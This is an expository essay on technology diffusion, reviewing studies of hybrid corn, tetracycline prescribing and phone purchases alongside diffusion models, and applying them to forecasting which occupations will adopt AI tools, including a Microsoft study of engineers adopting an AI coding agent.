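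Jonathan Skinner and Douglas Staiger returned to the dispute in *Technology Adoption from Hybrid Corn to Beta-Blockers* (2005), comparing US states' adoption of hybrid corn, tractors, computers and beta-blockers, which are cheap drugs that improve survival after a heart attack. States that adopted one early tended to adopt the others early. The leading states scored high on social capital, a measure of trust and participation in community life, and had high rates of high-school graduation in 1928. Income per head and population density did not account for the pattern.

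Beta-blockers are the hardest case to explain by profit alone. Fertile soil makes hybrid corn more valuable in Iowa than in Georgia, but a heart attack patient benefits from the drug in either state, so something else about the states must have affected adoption. It may have been the networks through which people shared information, or schooling, which makes it easier to judge new information independently. These explanations are closely related, and about 50 states are too few to tell them apart. The comparison suggests that an occupation that adopted earlier software quickly may also adopt AI quickly, even with no ties to AI producers.

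### Did doctors copy their colleagues?

The most influential study of social ties in adoption followed the spread of tetracycline, an antibiotic that went on sale in November 1953. James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel studied doctors in four small Illinois cities. Interviewers asked 228 doctors to name up to three colleagues with whom they discussed medical practice and up to three from whom they sought advice. The researchers then used pharmacy records to find when 125 general practitioners first prescribed the drug, whereas Ryan and Gross had relied on people's memories.

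Coleman, Katz and Menzel concluded that ties between doctors had sped up the adoption of a new drug. Among well-connected doctors, adoption accelerated as if each new prescriber recruited others, while among isolated doctors it rose more steadily. Their book, *Medical Innovation* (1966), became a standard reference for the idea that technologies spread by social contagion.

The study began as a project for the drug company Pfizer, which wanted to know whether its advertising worked, but the published analysis paid little attention to marketing. In *Medical Innovation Revisited*, Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001) reanalyzed the data with marketing included. Lederle, the first company to sell tetracycline, had budgeted for 105 mailings to every doctor in the United States in the first year, about two a week, in addition to sales visits and advertisements in most medical journals.

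Doctors' accounts resemble those of the Iowa farmers. When asked for their first source of information, 52% of adopters named salesmen and 10% named colleagues. When asked for their last source before adopting, 28% named colleagues and 5% named salesmen. But when doctors were asked what had influenced them most, the most common answer was salesmen (38%), followed by journal articles (23%) and colleagues (20%).

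Van den Bulte and Lilien modelled the adoption hazard, which is the chance that a doctor who hasn't yet prescribed the drug does so in the next month:

P = F(a·x + b·s).

The variable x stands for the doctor's characteristics, the season and the amount of advertising, and s for the share of the doctor's named colleagues who had already prescribed the drug. The weights a and b are estimated from the data, and F converts the sum into a probability. The researchers also tried versions of s based on doctors with the same set of contacts, who might copy one another out of rivalry. They measured advertising by counting pages in three journals, with a quarter of the accumulated effect fading each month.

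Ties seemed to matter a lot when the model left out advertising. Doctors whose contacts had all adopted had two to three times the odds of adopting compared with doctors whose contacts hadn't. When the researchers added advertising, the effect of ties became statistically insignificant in all four versions of the model and slightly negative in two of them. Lederle's advertising remained a significant predictor. The model predicted adoption about as well without the doctors' ties.

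This happened because Lederle's advertising and the share of a doctor's colleagues who had adopted both grew over time, so leaving advertising out of the model made its effect look like the influence of colleagues. However, advertising was the same for every doctor in a given month, so any other influence that rose steadily over the same period might have had a similar effect in the model. The study is therefore better evidence against the original claim about ties than for advertising as the explanation.

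Van den Bulte and Lilien's analysis also does not rule out peer effects among doctors. With only 121 doctors in the final analysis, it could easily have missed a modest effect. They also point out that their model treats hearing about a drug and judging it as a single step, which could hide colleagues' influence on the judgment. Tetracycline was also easy to judge because it resembled existing antibiotics, had fewer side effects and showed results quickly, so doctors had little reason to wait for a colleague's opinion.

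Later studies did find peer effects after taking marketing into account. *Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion* (Iyengar, Van den Bulte and colleagues, 2011) found that doctors' contacts influenced their adoption of a new drug, and that the influence depended on how much of the drug those contacts used. *The Role of Targeted Communication and Contagion in Product Adoption* found that both marketing and contagion affected adoption among doctors in Manhattan. It estimated the "social multiplier" of marketing, the extra effect from doctors influencing one another, at about 11%, which is small, at least in a market full of salesmen. Even with good marketing data, separating influence from similarity between contacts takes further statistical work.

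### Jobs that use new technologies spread slowly

The spread of corn and antibiotics shows how a product reaches its users. In *The Diffusion of New Technologies* (2025), Aakash Kalyani, Nicholas Bloom and co-authors studied something closer to occupations, how hiring related to a new technology spreads from one place to another. They picked out phrases for new technologies in patents, checked which of them companies later discussed with investors, and searched job advertisements for those phrases.

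Two areas, Silicon Valley and the corridor of cities in the north-eastern US, accounted for 56% of the technologies with the largest economic impact. Hiring then spread to other places but took around 50 years to disperse fully. Early jobs mostly went to highly skilled people, and the average skill level fell as the technology matured. The high-skill jobs spread the most slowly, and the places that pioneered a technology kept an advantage in those jobs for decades.

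This is the strongest support among these cases for the idea that closeness to producers has a lasting effect. But the study counts jobs, including jobs developing the technology, so a nurse who starts using a chatbot wouldn't be counted. The 50-year figure is therefore a better guide to where companies will hire specialists to build and run AI systems than to when existing workers will begin using them. It also doesn't show that personal contact keeps the jobs in place. Specialised employers and experienced workers attract each other, and would do so even if nobody learned anything from a neighbour.

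### What carries over to AI

The spread of hybrid corn suggests that forecasters should look at where AI producers choose to sell. Software development is a large, well-paid market, and it is the work AI producers know best because they do it themselves. Early adoption by programmers therefore fits both explanations, market size and closeness to producers, much as the spread of hybrid corn did when Griliches compared market density with distance. Occupations that rank high on only one of the two are more informative. Lawyers are a rich market but mostly far from AI producers, while technical writers are often close to them but a much smaller market. If AI follows the pattern of corn, producers will build good specialist tools for lawyers first.

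AI is much easier to try than corn seed, however. A farmer had to buy the seed, plant it and wait for the harvest, which gave him one result a year. An office worker can open a chatbot in a browser, often for free, and see an answer within seconds. A new chatbot reaches Atlanta and Des Moines on the same day, so the South doesn't face the long wait it had for suitable seed, though AI use still varies from place to place. This should shrink the head start that people near AI producers get from early access.

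AI use at work started very quickly after ChatGPT's release, but easy access has not made its later spread unusually fast. If adoption has a ceiling of 100%, the growth that Bick, Blandin and Deming found among American workers in the year to the second quarter of 2026 gives a speed of about 0.42 on Griliches's scale, slightly below that of corn in Georgia. The speed for managers is about 0.96, close to that of corn in Iowa. A lower ceiling would raise both figures. The comparison is rough because the corn figures count acres, and because an average over many occupations rises more slowly than the faster occupations in it. Still, managers and other workers can open the same chatbots, so waiting for the product to arrive can't explain the difference between them.

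AI agents and specialist software may bring that wait back. They need access to an organisation's own files, and a connection built for one hospital's patient records may not work at the next. As with hybrid seed, the supplier has to adapt the product to each setting and will presumably start with the most profitable ones. New tools could then reach some occupations years before others again.

Like tetracycline in the drug studies, chatbots are easy to try and give results quickly, so for simple uses people may not need anyone to persuade them. But a doctor could see within days whether an infection had cleared, while a paralegal who asks AI to check 200 contracts may not learn for years that it missed a clause. A colleague who has already found out where the tool fails would help that paralegal a lot. Peer effects should therefore be larger in work where mistakes are hard to spot than in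 work where the user can check the answer at a glance.

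## How is a forecast from network diffusion calculated, and what can make it wrong?

A network diffusion model takes the share of people who use AI now and the ties between them, and calculates the share who will use it one period later. To do this, it needs a number for how much one person's use raises the chance that another person starts, as when a paralegal starts using AI to check contracts because a colleague has shown her where it goes wrong. The calculation takes a few lines, but estimating the influence of ties is much harder. People with ties to each other also tend to be alike, work for the same employers and get the same software, so they may start using AI around the same time without influencing each other.

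### The Bass model

The best-known diffusion model comes from marketing. Frank Bass published it in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) and tested it on sales of eleven products. He assumed that the timing of a person's first purchase depends on how many people have already bought. As Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn (2007) explain in *The Bass Model*, the adoption hazard is

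hazard = p + q × (share who have already adopted).

Here p is the chance that someone adopts regardless of what other people do, and q is how much the hazard grows as others adopt, an effect the model treats as word of mouth. Multiplying the hazard by the number of people who haven't bought yet gives the next period's sales.

One example is a room temperature control unit with a p of 0.1, a q of 0.41 and a market of 16 million people. In the first period, 10% of the market buys, or 1.6 million people. In the second, the hazard is 0.1 + 0.41 × 0.1 = 14.1%, and 14.4 million people remain, so about 2.03 million buy. In the third, sales reach about 2.39 million. Eventually so few people are left that sales fall, even though the hazard keeps rising. If q is smaller than p, sales are highest at launch, as with blockbuster films.

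A forecast can go wrong if q is read as evidence of imitation. If p is zero, the Bass model becomes the logistic curve, and q is its speed. For AI use among American workers, that speed was about 0.42, assuming that everyone eventually adopts. This looks normal, since the online textbook chapter *Product Adoption and Diffusion* gives average values of q between 0.38 and 0.53. But the same rise in adoption, from 35.1% to 45.2% in a year, also fits a model with no imitation, in which 15.6% of the remaining non-users start each year regardless of what anyone else does. A year later, the logistic model predicts 55.7% and the model without imitation 53.7%, a difference that surveys could easily miss. Five years after the 45.2% figure, they predict 87% and 76%.

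More data would help to choose between them. Lilien and colleagues recommend at least four observations of past sales, but point out that by then a company has already made its main investment decisions. Forecasters can instead borrow p and q from an earlier product, but most of the available examples are products that succeeded, so these forecasts tend to be too optimistic.

The basic model also assumes that everyone can come into contact with everyone else. Under that assumption, a roofer is as close to software developers as a software tester is, so the model can't predict which occupation AI will reach next.

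### Thresholds

The Bass model assumes that everyone who has not yet adopted is equally likely to adopt at a given time. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter instead let people differ in their thresholds. A person's threshold is the share of a group that must do something before that person joins in. His main example is a riot, but he also applied the idea to innovations, such as birth control in Korean villages, where some women might wait until enough of their neighbours use it.

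If F(x) is the share of people with a threshold of x or lower, and r(t) is the share who have joined by period t, then

r(t+1) = F(r(t)).

The process stops when r and F(r) are equal. Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square with thresholds of 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with a threshold of 1 to join, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would join the first person, so changing one person's threshold by 1 reduces the number of rioters from 100 to one.

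This result doesn't depend on evenly spaced thresholds. Suppose the thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. With a standard deviation of 12, the process stops at about 4 people out of 100, but with a standard deviation of 13, practically everyone joins after about a dozen rounds. Two occupations with the same average attitude to AI could therefore end up at very different levels of use, and a survey that reported only averages would not show which one will use AI more.

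Forecasts also depend on whom people are assumed to copy. Almirall, Willmott and Cortés (2026), in *When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades*, simulated 1,000 firms and a digital technology with ten times the average return of conventional business. When firms adopted because enough of their neighbours had, adoption barely moved from the initial 1%. When firms looked only at neighbours doing better than themselves, adoption took off in nearly every run. Almirall and colleagues chose settings close to the tipping point to make differences between the rules visible, and they describe the model as an explanation of a mechanism, not a forecast.

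Henley (2026), in *You probably use AI because your colleagues use AI*, applies Granovetter's equation to AI tools and notes that high thresholds or a disconnected network can stop the tools from spreading. Thresholds are hard for forecasters to observe. If a worker starts using AI when 30% of her colleagues do, her threshold may be 30%, or it may be 5% and she was too busy to try AI earlier.

### A forecast with exposure and ties

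A hazard model can combine task exposure with ties between occupations. It replaces the constant p with a term for exposure and replaces the share of all people who have adopted with an average over the occupations whose members an occupation deals with:

A_i(t+1) = A_i(t) + (1 − A_i(t)) · (a·E_i + b·Σ_j w_ij·A_j(t)).

A_i(t) is adoption in occupation i in period t, so 1 − A_i(t) is the share of its members who haven't adopted. E_i is the occupation's task exposure, from 0 to 1. The weight w_ij is the share of occupation i's ties that go to occupation j. An occupation's weights add up to 1, including a weight on itself for contact between its own members. a and b determine how strongly exposure and ties raise the hazard. The weights also capture producer proximity, because an occupation close to AI producers has a large weight on software developers.

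In an invented example, a = 0.05, b = 0.4, and developers are at 60% adoption. Occupation P has close ties to developers, while occupation T has higher task exposure but its workers are mostly connected to each other. Both P and T start at 10% adoption.

| Occupation | Exposure | Weight on developers | Weight on P | Weight on T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| T | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.9 |

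Average adoption among P's contacts is 0.6 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.1 × 10% = 40%. P's hazard is 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.185, and 90% of its members haven't adopted yet, so its adoption rises to 10% + 90% × 0.185, or 26.7%. Average adoption among T's contacts is 12.5%. T's hazard is 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.09, so its adoption rises to 18.1%.

With b = 0, P reaches 12.3% and T reaches 13.6%. The order flips, because T is ahead on exposure and P is ahead on ties. Repeating the calculation, with developers kept at 60% for simplicity, gives these adoption rates:

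| Period | P, with ties (%) | T, with ties (%) | P, b = 0 (%) | T, b = 0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 26.7 | 18.1 | 12.3 | 13.6 |
| 3 | 55.3 | 39.8 | 16.6 | 20.4 |
| 5 | 75.6 | 64.3 | 20.7 | 26.6 |
| 8 | 91.5 | 89.6 | 26.5 | 35.1 |

P's lead is about 16 points in period 3 but only 2 points in period 8, so its ties to developers mainly make it adopt earlier. The lead shrinks partly because everyone eventually adopts under the formula. Replacing the 1 in 1 − A_i(t) with a separate ceiling for each occupation would allow some gaps to last.

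The columns with b = 0 show slower growth than a real forecast without ties would, because a forecaster who left out ties would estimate a larger value of a from the same past growth. T would still come first, because it has higher exposure and both occupations start at the same level.

In this example, the order is much easier to get right than the speed. P leads T after one period as long as b is above about 0.055, so the forecast would still put the right occupation first if its b were seven times too high. The order would also hold if P's weight on developers fell from 0.6 to about 0.13. In both cases, the forecast of P's adoption would be badly off. Predicting that AI will reach P within two years therefore requires an accurate b, but a rough estimate is often enough to predict that it will reach P before T.

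### Gravity and the spread of skills

The weights in the example are invented, and a real forecast needs a way to calculate them. One candidate is the gravity equation, which economists use for trade. Two large countries close to each other trade a lot, as two heavy bodies attract each other strongly. Cantillan and Bucca (2026), in *Structurally Conditioned Diffusion Reproduces Skills-Based Stratification*, apply it to the spread of skill requirements between occupations:

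P_ijk ∝ M_i · M_j · S_k / D_ij^γ.

The left side is the chance that a requirement for skill k spreads from occupation i to occupation j. M_i is occupation i's capacity to pass skills on, and M_j is occupation j's capacity to absorb them. S_k reflects how easily the skill spreads, D_ij is the distance between the occupations, and γ determines how quickly the chance falls with distance. If γ were 2, doubling the distance would cut the chance to a quarter.

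Cantillan and Bucca used O\*NET ratings from 2015 and 2024 for 873 occupations and 161 skills, fields of knowledge and abilities. They counted an occupation as specialised in a skill if the skill mattered more there than in the average occupation. A skill had an opportunity to spread whenever one occupation was specialised in it in 2015 and another was not. For each of these opportunities, about 17.3 million in all, they checked whether the second occupation had become specialised by 2024. They measured the distance between two occupations by how much their skill profiles differed.

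Their main result is that the direction in which skills spread depends on the type of skill. Requirements for thinking and social skills became established in better-paid occupations in 20.7% of opportunities and in worse-paid ones in 14.9%. For physical and sensory skills, the figures were 10.3% for better-paid occupations and 19.5% for worse-paid ones. For instance, nursing occupations came to require more clinical informatics and digital documentation, which administrative healthcare jobs already used, but nursing's physical patient-care skills did not spread to those jobs.

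Once Cantillan and Bucca accounted for distance and for the fixed traits of one occupation in each pair, thinking and social skills faced no strong barrier in either direction, while physical skills still moved mainly downwards. They could not account for the fixed traits of both occupations at once, because the pay gap between them is a fixed trait of the pair.

The idea that a tie between two occupations can be stronger in one direction than the other is useful for AI forecasts. Developers may influence technical writers more than technical writers influence developers, so w_ij and w_ji should be separate numbers. The estimates themselves are harder to apply to AI because they describe what jobs require, and a job can require skills such as "critical thinking" for decades before anyone in it uses AI.

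Cantillan and Bucca acknowledge that they did not observe any skill passing from one occupation to another. Two similar occupations may have changed together because the same software or regulation affected both. The distance Cantillan and Bucca use measures how similar two occupations are, not how much contact they have, so a forecaster who builds weights from it would be assuming that similar occupations influence each other.

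### When similar people adopt together

*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) gives several reasons why Ian might jump off a bridge after his friend Joey does. Joey's example might have inspired him, they might have become friends through a shared love of thrills, or the bridge might be collapsing and jumping might be safer than staying. Similarly, if a technical writer and a developer both use AI, the developer may have shown the writer how, or the writer may have joined a software company because she likes trying new tools.

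Holding Joey back would keep Ian on the bridge only if Ian is copying him. But Shalizi and Thomas prove that observation alone can't separate influence from homophily when the friends share an unmeasured trait. Joey's past behaviour is evidence of how much he loves thrills and, because he and Ian are friends, of how much Ian does too. It therefore helps predict what Ian will do next, even if Ian never pays Joey any attention. Knowing Ian's own past behaviour reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

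Shalizi and Thomas also tested a popular argument for influence. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, then Joey should affect Ian more than Ian affects Joey, whereas a shared trait should make the association equally strong in both directions. They simulated networks of 400 people who preferred friends similar to themselves and had no influence on one another. In about 77% of 5,000 runs, the estimated effect of the named friend on the person who named them was still larger than the reverse, as it would be if the influence were real.

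This matters because we don't know all the reasons some occupations work near developers. Curiosity about software, comfort with trial and error, and a manager who tolerates experiments could each bring people close to AI producers and make them adopt AI early. To rule this out, researchers would have to measure the traits that lead to ties or those that lead to adoption. Surveys of AI use by occupation measure few of these traits.

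A forecaster can also make the opposite mistake and attribute to exposure an effect that influence caused. In another simulation, Shalizi and Thomas gave each person a trait and assigned their choice by coin flip, so the two were unrelated at first. People with the same trait were more likely to be connected, and people occasionally copied a neighbour's choice. After a while the trait predicted the choice, only because copying had made each cluster more uniform. In one run, the correlation between the two changed sign over time.

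Occupations with similar exposure scores probably have more contact with each other than with occupations whose scores are very different. If their members copy each other, exposure will appear to have a larger effect on adoption than it does, so a will be too high and b too low. Correcting for these problems therefore does not necessarily favour task exposure.

### Manski's mirror

The economist Charles Manski called a related difficulty the reflection problem. Someone who knows nothing about optics could watch a person and their mirror image move together without being able to tell whether the image causes the person's movements, the person causes the image's, or something else moves both. Similarly, as Manski (2006) explains in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, members of a group may behave alike because each responds to the others, or because they have similar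 traits and face similar conditions.

A little algebra shows how this affects exposure scores. Suppose a worker's chance of using AI is γ times the occupation's exposure plus β times average adoption in the occupation, where β is the peer effect. (This γ has nothing to do with the one in the gravity equation.) Average adoption A must then satisfy

A = γE + βA, so A = γE / (1 − β).

With γ = 0.8 and no peer effect, an occupation with an exposure of 0.5 reaches 40%. It also reaches 40% with γ = 0.4 and a peer effect of β = 0.5. The two versions agree for every other exposure score too, so surveying more workers or more occupations won't reveal which is right. Everyone in an occupation has the same exposure score, so there is no variation within occupations that could separate the effect of exposure from the effect of peers.

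*Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (Manski, 1991) gives the general conditions for estimating a peer effect. The variables that define the groups must be "moderately" related to the variables that directly affect behaviour. The peer effect can't be estimated if the group variables fully determine the others. It also can't be estimated if the two sets are unrelated, because every group then has the same average behaviour.

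The hazard model avoids part of this problem because b applies to adoption in other occupations in the previous period. This helps if some occupations have ties to developers for reasons unrelated to their tasks, but much less if the forecaster calculates both the ties and the exposure scores from O\*NET, since occupations with similar skills will then tend to have similar scores. Records of real contact, such as meetings or code reviews, are a better source for the weights.

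### Shared shocks and products made for the makers

People with social ties also share surroundings. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) calls this environmental confounding and treats it as a separate source of error from homophily. An employer might give an AI assistant to its developers and technical writers on the same day. If the developers start using it within a week and the writers take a month, the data will look as if the habit had spread from the developers to the writers. Lederle's advertising caused the same kind of error in the original tetracycline study. A new model release, a price cut or a legal department's ban on chatbots can cause it too.

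Some shocks affect everyone, and a forecaster can remove their effect by comparing occupations in the same month. The effect of a building-wide licence is harder to remove because the licence reaches people who work together. The best way to remove it is to compare teams in the same company that have the same licence but different amounts of contact with developers.

AI producers may also build first for the work they know. An engineer who builds a coding assistant can use it the same afternoon, quickly check much of its code by running it, and fix the tool where it fails. To build an equally good tool for insurance claims, the engineer would have to find claims handlers willing to help, get access to confidential files and learn what counts as a good decision, which may become clear only months later. So coding tools should come early, followed by tools for neighbouring work such as testing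 software, analysing data and writing documentation.

Occupations near developers would then adopt early because the first good products suit them, even if their workers never spoke to a developer. The high rates of AI use in computing are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it, because producers seeking profit would have started with much the same occupations.

In the hazard model, this kind of closeness belongs in E, which should describe how well today's products handle an occupation's tasks. Most exposure scores describe what AI could do in principle, so the advantage technical writers get from well-made tools would be counted in b instead. The forecast would then work until producers turned to other occupations. If they released an equally good tool for occupation T, adoption in T would jump even though T's ties had not changed, and a model that relied on ties would miss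 it. A forecaster can check for this by adding the release dates of specialist products to the model. If closeness to developers then stops predicting adoption, the products probably explain its apparent effect.

A b that partly reflects homophily, shared licences or product design can therefore still give good forecasts until those circumstances change. It is a poor guide to whether an intervention, such as seating lawyers next to engineers, would speed up adoption.

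### How large the error can be

Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan (2009), in *Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks*, measured the error for Yahoo! Go, a mobile phone product that offered news and other services and launched in July 2007. They followed its spread for five months through a network of 27.4 million users of Yahoo's instant messenger. They had 46 facts about each user, including age, location, type of phone and which pages the user read.

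At first sight, the service looked highly contagious. By the end, the share of adopters among an adopter's contacts was five times as high as among a non-adopter's. Friends were also 100% to 500% more likely to adopt within two days of each other than if adoption dates had been shuffled at random.

Aral and colleagues then estimated influence in two ways. The simple method compared users who had at least one friend on Yahoo! Go with users picked at random. In the first two-week comparison, users with such a friend were nine times as likely to have adopted the service. The better method used the 46 facts to calculate each user's chance of having a friend on the service, then paired users who had one with users who were just as likely to have one but did not. In these pairs, the user with the friend was only about three times as likely to adopt. For users with four or more friends on the service,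 the simple estimate was seven times the matched one.

The study concluded that earlier methods overestimated influence by 300–700%. Among users with a friend on the service, similarity between friends accounted for more than half of adoption, and influence for at most 49.8%.

This figure is an upper limit because matching removes only the similarities that the researchers could measure, or that correlate with those. Two friends who both loved gadgets would still be counted as influencing each other if that shared interest didn't show up in the data on their phones or reading. Shalizi and Thomas make this criticism, though they call the study sophisticated.

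The simple method was most misleading soon after launch, because the earliest adopters were unusually similar to each other and unusually different from their other friends. The available data on AI, and especially on AI agents, come mostly from early adopters, many of them in computing, so a naive estimate of b is likely to be least accurate with these data.

The invented example shows roughly how such an error changes a forecast, although Aral and colleagues' ratios don't translate exactly into b. With b at 0.4, the forecast after one period was 26.7% for P and 18.1% for T. If that b is three times too high, the corrected forecast is about 17% for P and 15% for T. If it is seven times too high, the two are almost equal, at 14.3% and 14.2%.

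The reason for the spread also affects later adoption. Aral and colleagues point out that influence reinforces itself because each new adopter can recruit others, whereas adoption through similarity depends on how many people have the traits that lead to it. A forecast that mistakes similarity for influence will predict that AI keeps spreading at the same rate from computing occupations to less similar ones, when the spread may slow sharply at the edge of the similar group.

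Easley, Patacchini and colleagues (2020), in *Multidimensional diffusion processes in dynamic online networks*, used machine learning to infer people's preferences from what they had adopted before. Matching people on these preferences reduced the estimated influence of peers much more than matching on other observable characteristics did. For occupations, the equivalent would be a history of adopting earlier software, which the comparison of American states also suggested would be informative.

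### Lost phones

Matching can't account for traits that the data don't capture. A cleaner approach is to find something that makes one person adopt for reasons unrelated to their friends. In *Peer Effects in Product Adoption*, Bailey, Johnston and colleagues (2022) used broken and lost phones, since people who lose a phone often buy a new one. Suppose Ian loses his phone, which has nothing to do with whether his friend Joey likes gadgets. If Ian buys a new phone and Joey is then more likely to buy one soon afterwards than he otherwise would have been, Ian's purchase probably influenced him.

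Bailey and colleagues used Facebook data on American users in four weeks of May 2016, about 329 million observations, each covering one user in one week. A program found about 65,000 public posts a week from people who said they had just lost or broken a phone. Around 9% of these people got a new phone that week, compared with 0.93% of all users. Bailey and colleagues also ran the test with the end of a phone contract as the trigger. Many American contracts at the time lasted two years, and customers often bought a new phone when theirs ended.

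When a friend bought a phone because they had lost their old one, a user's chance of buying one in the following week rose by 0.040 percentage points. The normal weekly chance was only 0.93%, and the average user had more than 300 friends, so these small increases added up. When the friend bought because of a contract renewal, the estimate was 0.022 points, with a margin of error that includes zero. Averaging the two estimates, Bailey and colleagues calculated that every hundred purchases caused about eight more the next week. Over four months, one extra purchase by a friend added 0.6 points to a 14.8% chance of buying, so friends did more than bring forward purchases that people had already planned.

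An ordinary regression without either trigger gave 0.032 points, between the two, so the large error in the Yahoo! study did not appear here. One likely reason is that this regression compared people of similar age, sex, education and state who had the same kind of phone, the same carrier and a similar number of friends, whereas Aral and colleagues' ninefold figure came from a comparison with random users. Careful controls may therefore remove much of the error, at least for a product that almost everyone already owns.

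Bailey and colleagues suggest that people who announce a broken phone on Facebook and replace it at once may care about phones more than most and have more influence on their friends. If so, the estimates based on lost phones could be too high for the average person, and the ordinary regression estimate could be too high by about the same amount.

They also found that friends who lived nearby had more influence, and that people were most likely to follow a friend's choice of brand when it was one of the cheaper, less familiar ones. Both findings suggest that people were learning from each other, since there is more to learn about an unfamiliar phone than about an iPhone. Many AI tools are unfamiliar, so the peer effect on AI use at work could be larger than on phone purchases. Measuring it would require a chance event comparable to losing a phone, such as a lottery for scarce software licences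 or a transfer between teams for reasons unrelated to AI.

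## Do workers take up AI because their colleagues use it?

Workers are more likely to start using an AI tool when the people around them already use it, but it is hard to tell how much of this is due to their influence. The most detailed evidence comes from *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026), which draws on records of tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools, and they disclose this in the paper.

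### How an AI agent spread among Microsoft's engineers

The tool was Copilot CLI, an AI agent from GitHub, which Microsoft owns. An engineer types an instruction into the command line, a text window for controlling a computer, and the agent writes code, edits files and runs programs. Microsoft's engineers had had older forms of Copilot in their code editors for several years, so the study is about the move from an AI assistant to an AI agent.

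Murphy-Hill and colleagues started with everyone at Microsoft who had a software engineer's job title. They left out engineers with past or present access to Claude Code, a rival agent from Anthropic, and those who had used Copilot CLI before 5 January 2026. Everyone who remained could have started using Copilot CLI on that date. The researchers recorded who opened it for the first time in each week until 29 April. Earlier studies of how developers adopt AI had mostly relied on surveys and interviews. A few looked for traces of AI in public code, but this method can't distinguish people who don't use AI from people who use it without leaving a trace.

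For each engineer and week, the researchers checked which colleagues had used Copilot CLI in the previous 14 days. They looked at three groups:

- Code-review peers had exchanged at least three code reviews with the engineer in the 13 weeks before the rollout.
- Skip-level peers reported up to the same manager's manager, known as the skip-level manager.
- The third group was just the engineer's direct manager.

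Because of the 14-day window, colleagues' use always came before the engineer's own. Code-review ties also dated from before the rollout, so using the tool couldn't change who counted as a reviewer.

The researchers estimated an adoption hazard, much as Van den Bulte and Lilien did for doctors. They compared engineers in the same week and the same broad division, and held constant their career stage, years at Microsoft, earlier use of Copilot, and coding activity, measured by pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). For each trait, the table gives the change in the odds of trying Copilot CLI and of continuing to use it, compared with engineers who had none of that trait.

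| Engineer's situation | Odds of first use | Odds of continued use |
|---|---|---|
| At least a quarter of code-review peers used it | +54% | Similar rise |
| At least a quarter of skip-level peers used it | +216% | +66% |
| Direct manager used it | +82% | +22% |
| Used Copilot in the code editor on 60 or more days | +83% | 12–15% lower |
| Created two or more pull requests a week | +34% | +31% |

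Seniority and time at the company mattered much less. Junior engineers had 13–14% lower odds of trying the tool than mid-level ones, and people in their first year had 11% higher odds than those with 5 to 15 years at Microsoft.

### What 216% higher odds means

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so "216% higher odds" does not mean "216% more likely". Suppose, as a made-up baseline, that an engineer with no skip-level peers on Copilot CLI has a 5% chance of trying it in a given week. Her odds are 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.053. Odds that are 216% higher are 3.16 times as high, or 0.166, which gives a chance of 0.166 / 1.166 = 14.3%. That makes her a little under three times as likely to try the tool.

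The odds ratio and the ratio of the chances differ more as the event becomes more common. With a baseline of 30%, the same odds ratio raises the chance to 57.5%, which is less than double. If the weekly chances stayed at 5% and 14.3%, about 34% of the first group and 71% of the second would have tried Copilot CLI after eight weeks.

### Why trying differs from staying

Murphy-Hill and colleagues counted engineers as having continued if they used Copilot CLI on at least 5 of the 14 days starting with their first use. Use by skip-level peers and managers was much more weakly linked to continued use than to first use. People can quickly try a tool that everyone is talking about, but using it regularly makes sense only if it suits their work. The busiest coders had more work to hand to the agent and were more likely to keep using it.

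Engineers who had used Copilot in their code editor were more likely to try Copilot CLI but less likely to keep using it. The researchers suggest that these engineers had a familiar tool to go back to. Daniel Russo, a software engineering researcher quoted in LeadDev's *AI-coding agents spread through peer pressure, not mandates* (2026), said that trying a tool is social, but continuing to use it depends on fit.

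The link may also be weaker because of who tries the tool. An engineer who starts when nobody nearby uses it is probably already keen. When a whole department uses it, less enthusiastic people try it too, and more of them drop out. Colleagues could therefore be helping people to continue even if the figures don't show it clearly.

Code-review peers are the exception. Their use of the agent predicted whether an engineer would keep using it about as well as it predicted whether the engineer would try it. Reviewers see an engineer's code and can point out what the agent got wrong, so they may be able to help in ways a distant colleague can't. But the researchers didn't record what reviewers told each other.

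### Influence or the same boss?

Murphy-Hill and colleagues conclude that first use "spread primarily through social networks", but acknowledge that they cannot separate influence from homophily. This problem is smaller because managers assign many of the ties and because the researchers controlled for use of an earlier AI tool, the kind of adoption history that Easley and colleagues found useful. But engineers who like experimenting may still end up on the same teams.

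Shared circumstances are a bigger worry, especially for the 216% figure. Comparing people within broad divisions removes the effect of a division-wide campaign, but not the effect of a director telling 80 people to try the tool. Skip-level peers share that director by definition. They also probably have less personal contact than code reviewers do, so it is suspicious that their use had by far the strongest link with first use. LeadDev interprets the pattern as engineers noticing what the wider organisation values. It also contrasts peers with mandates and training courses, but the researchers didn't measure mandates or training, so they couldn't have found that peers mattered more.

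The same category also means different things for the two groups. If an engineer has three regular code reviewers, one user among them is enough to reach 25%. In a group of 60 skip-level peers it takes 15 users, which suggests that something has affected the whole group.

The 54% figure for code reviewers is therefore probably the better guide to personal influence. The researchers estimated all three effects together, so this figure is adjusted for how many skip-level peers used the tool, which removes some of the influences shared across the department. If an engineer's weekly chance of trying Copilot CLI were 5%, this effect would raise it to 7.5%. Homophily could still account for part of that rise.

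### A lottery for licences

Random assignment of licences avoids some of these problems, and Microsoft had earlier run such an experiment with a different product. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) covers 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Half, chosen at random, received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Outlook, Word and Teams. No firm could buy more than 300 licences, and the median worker had only one close coworker with access.

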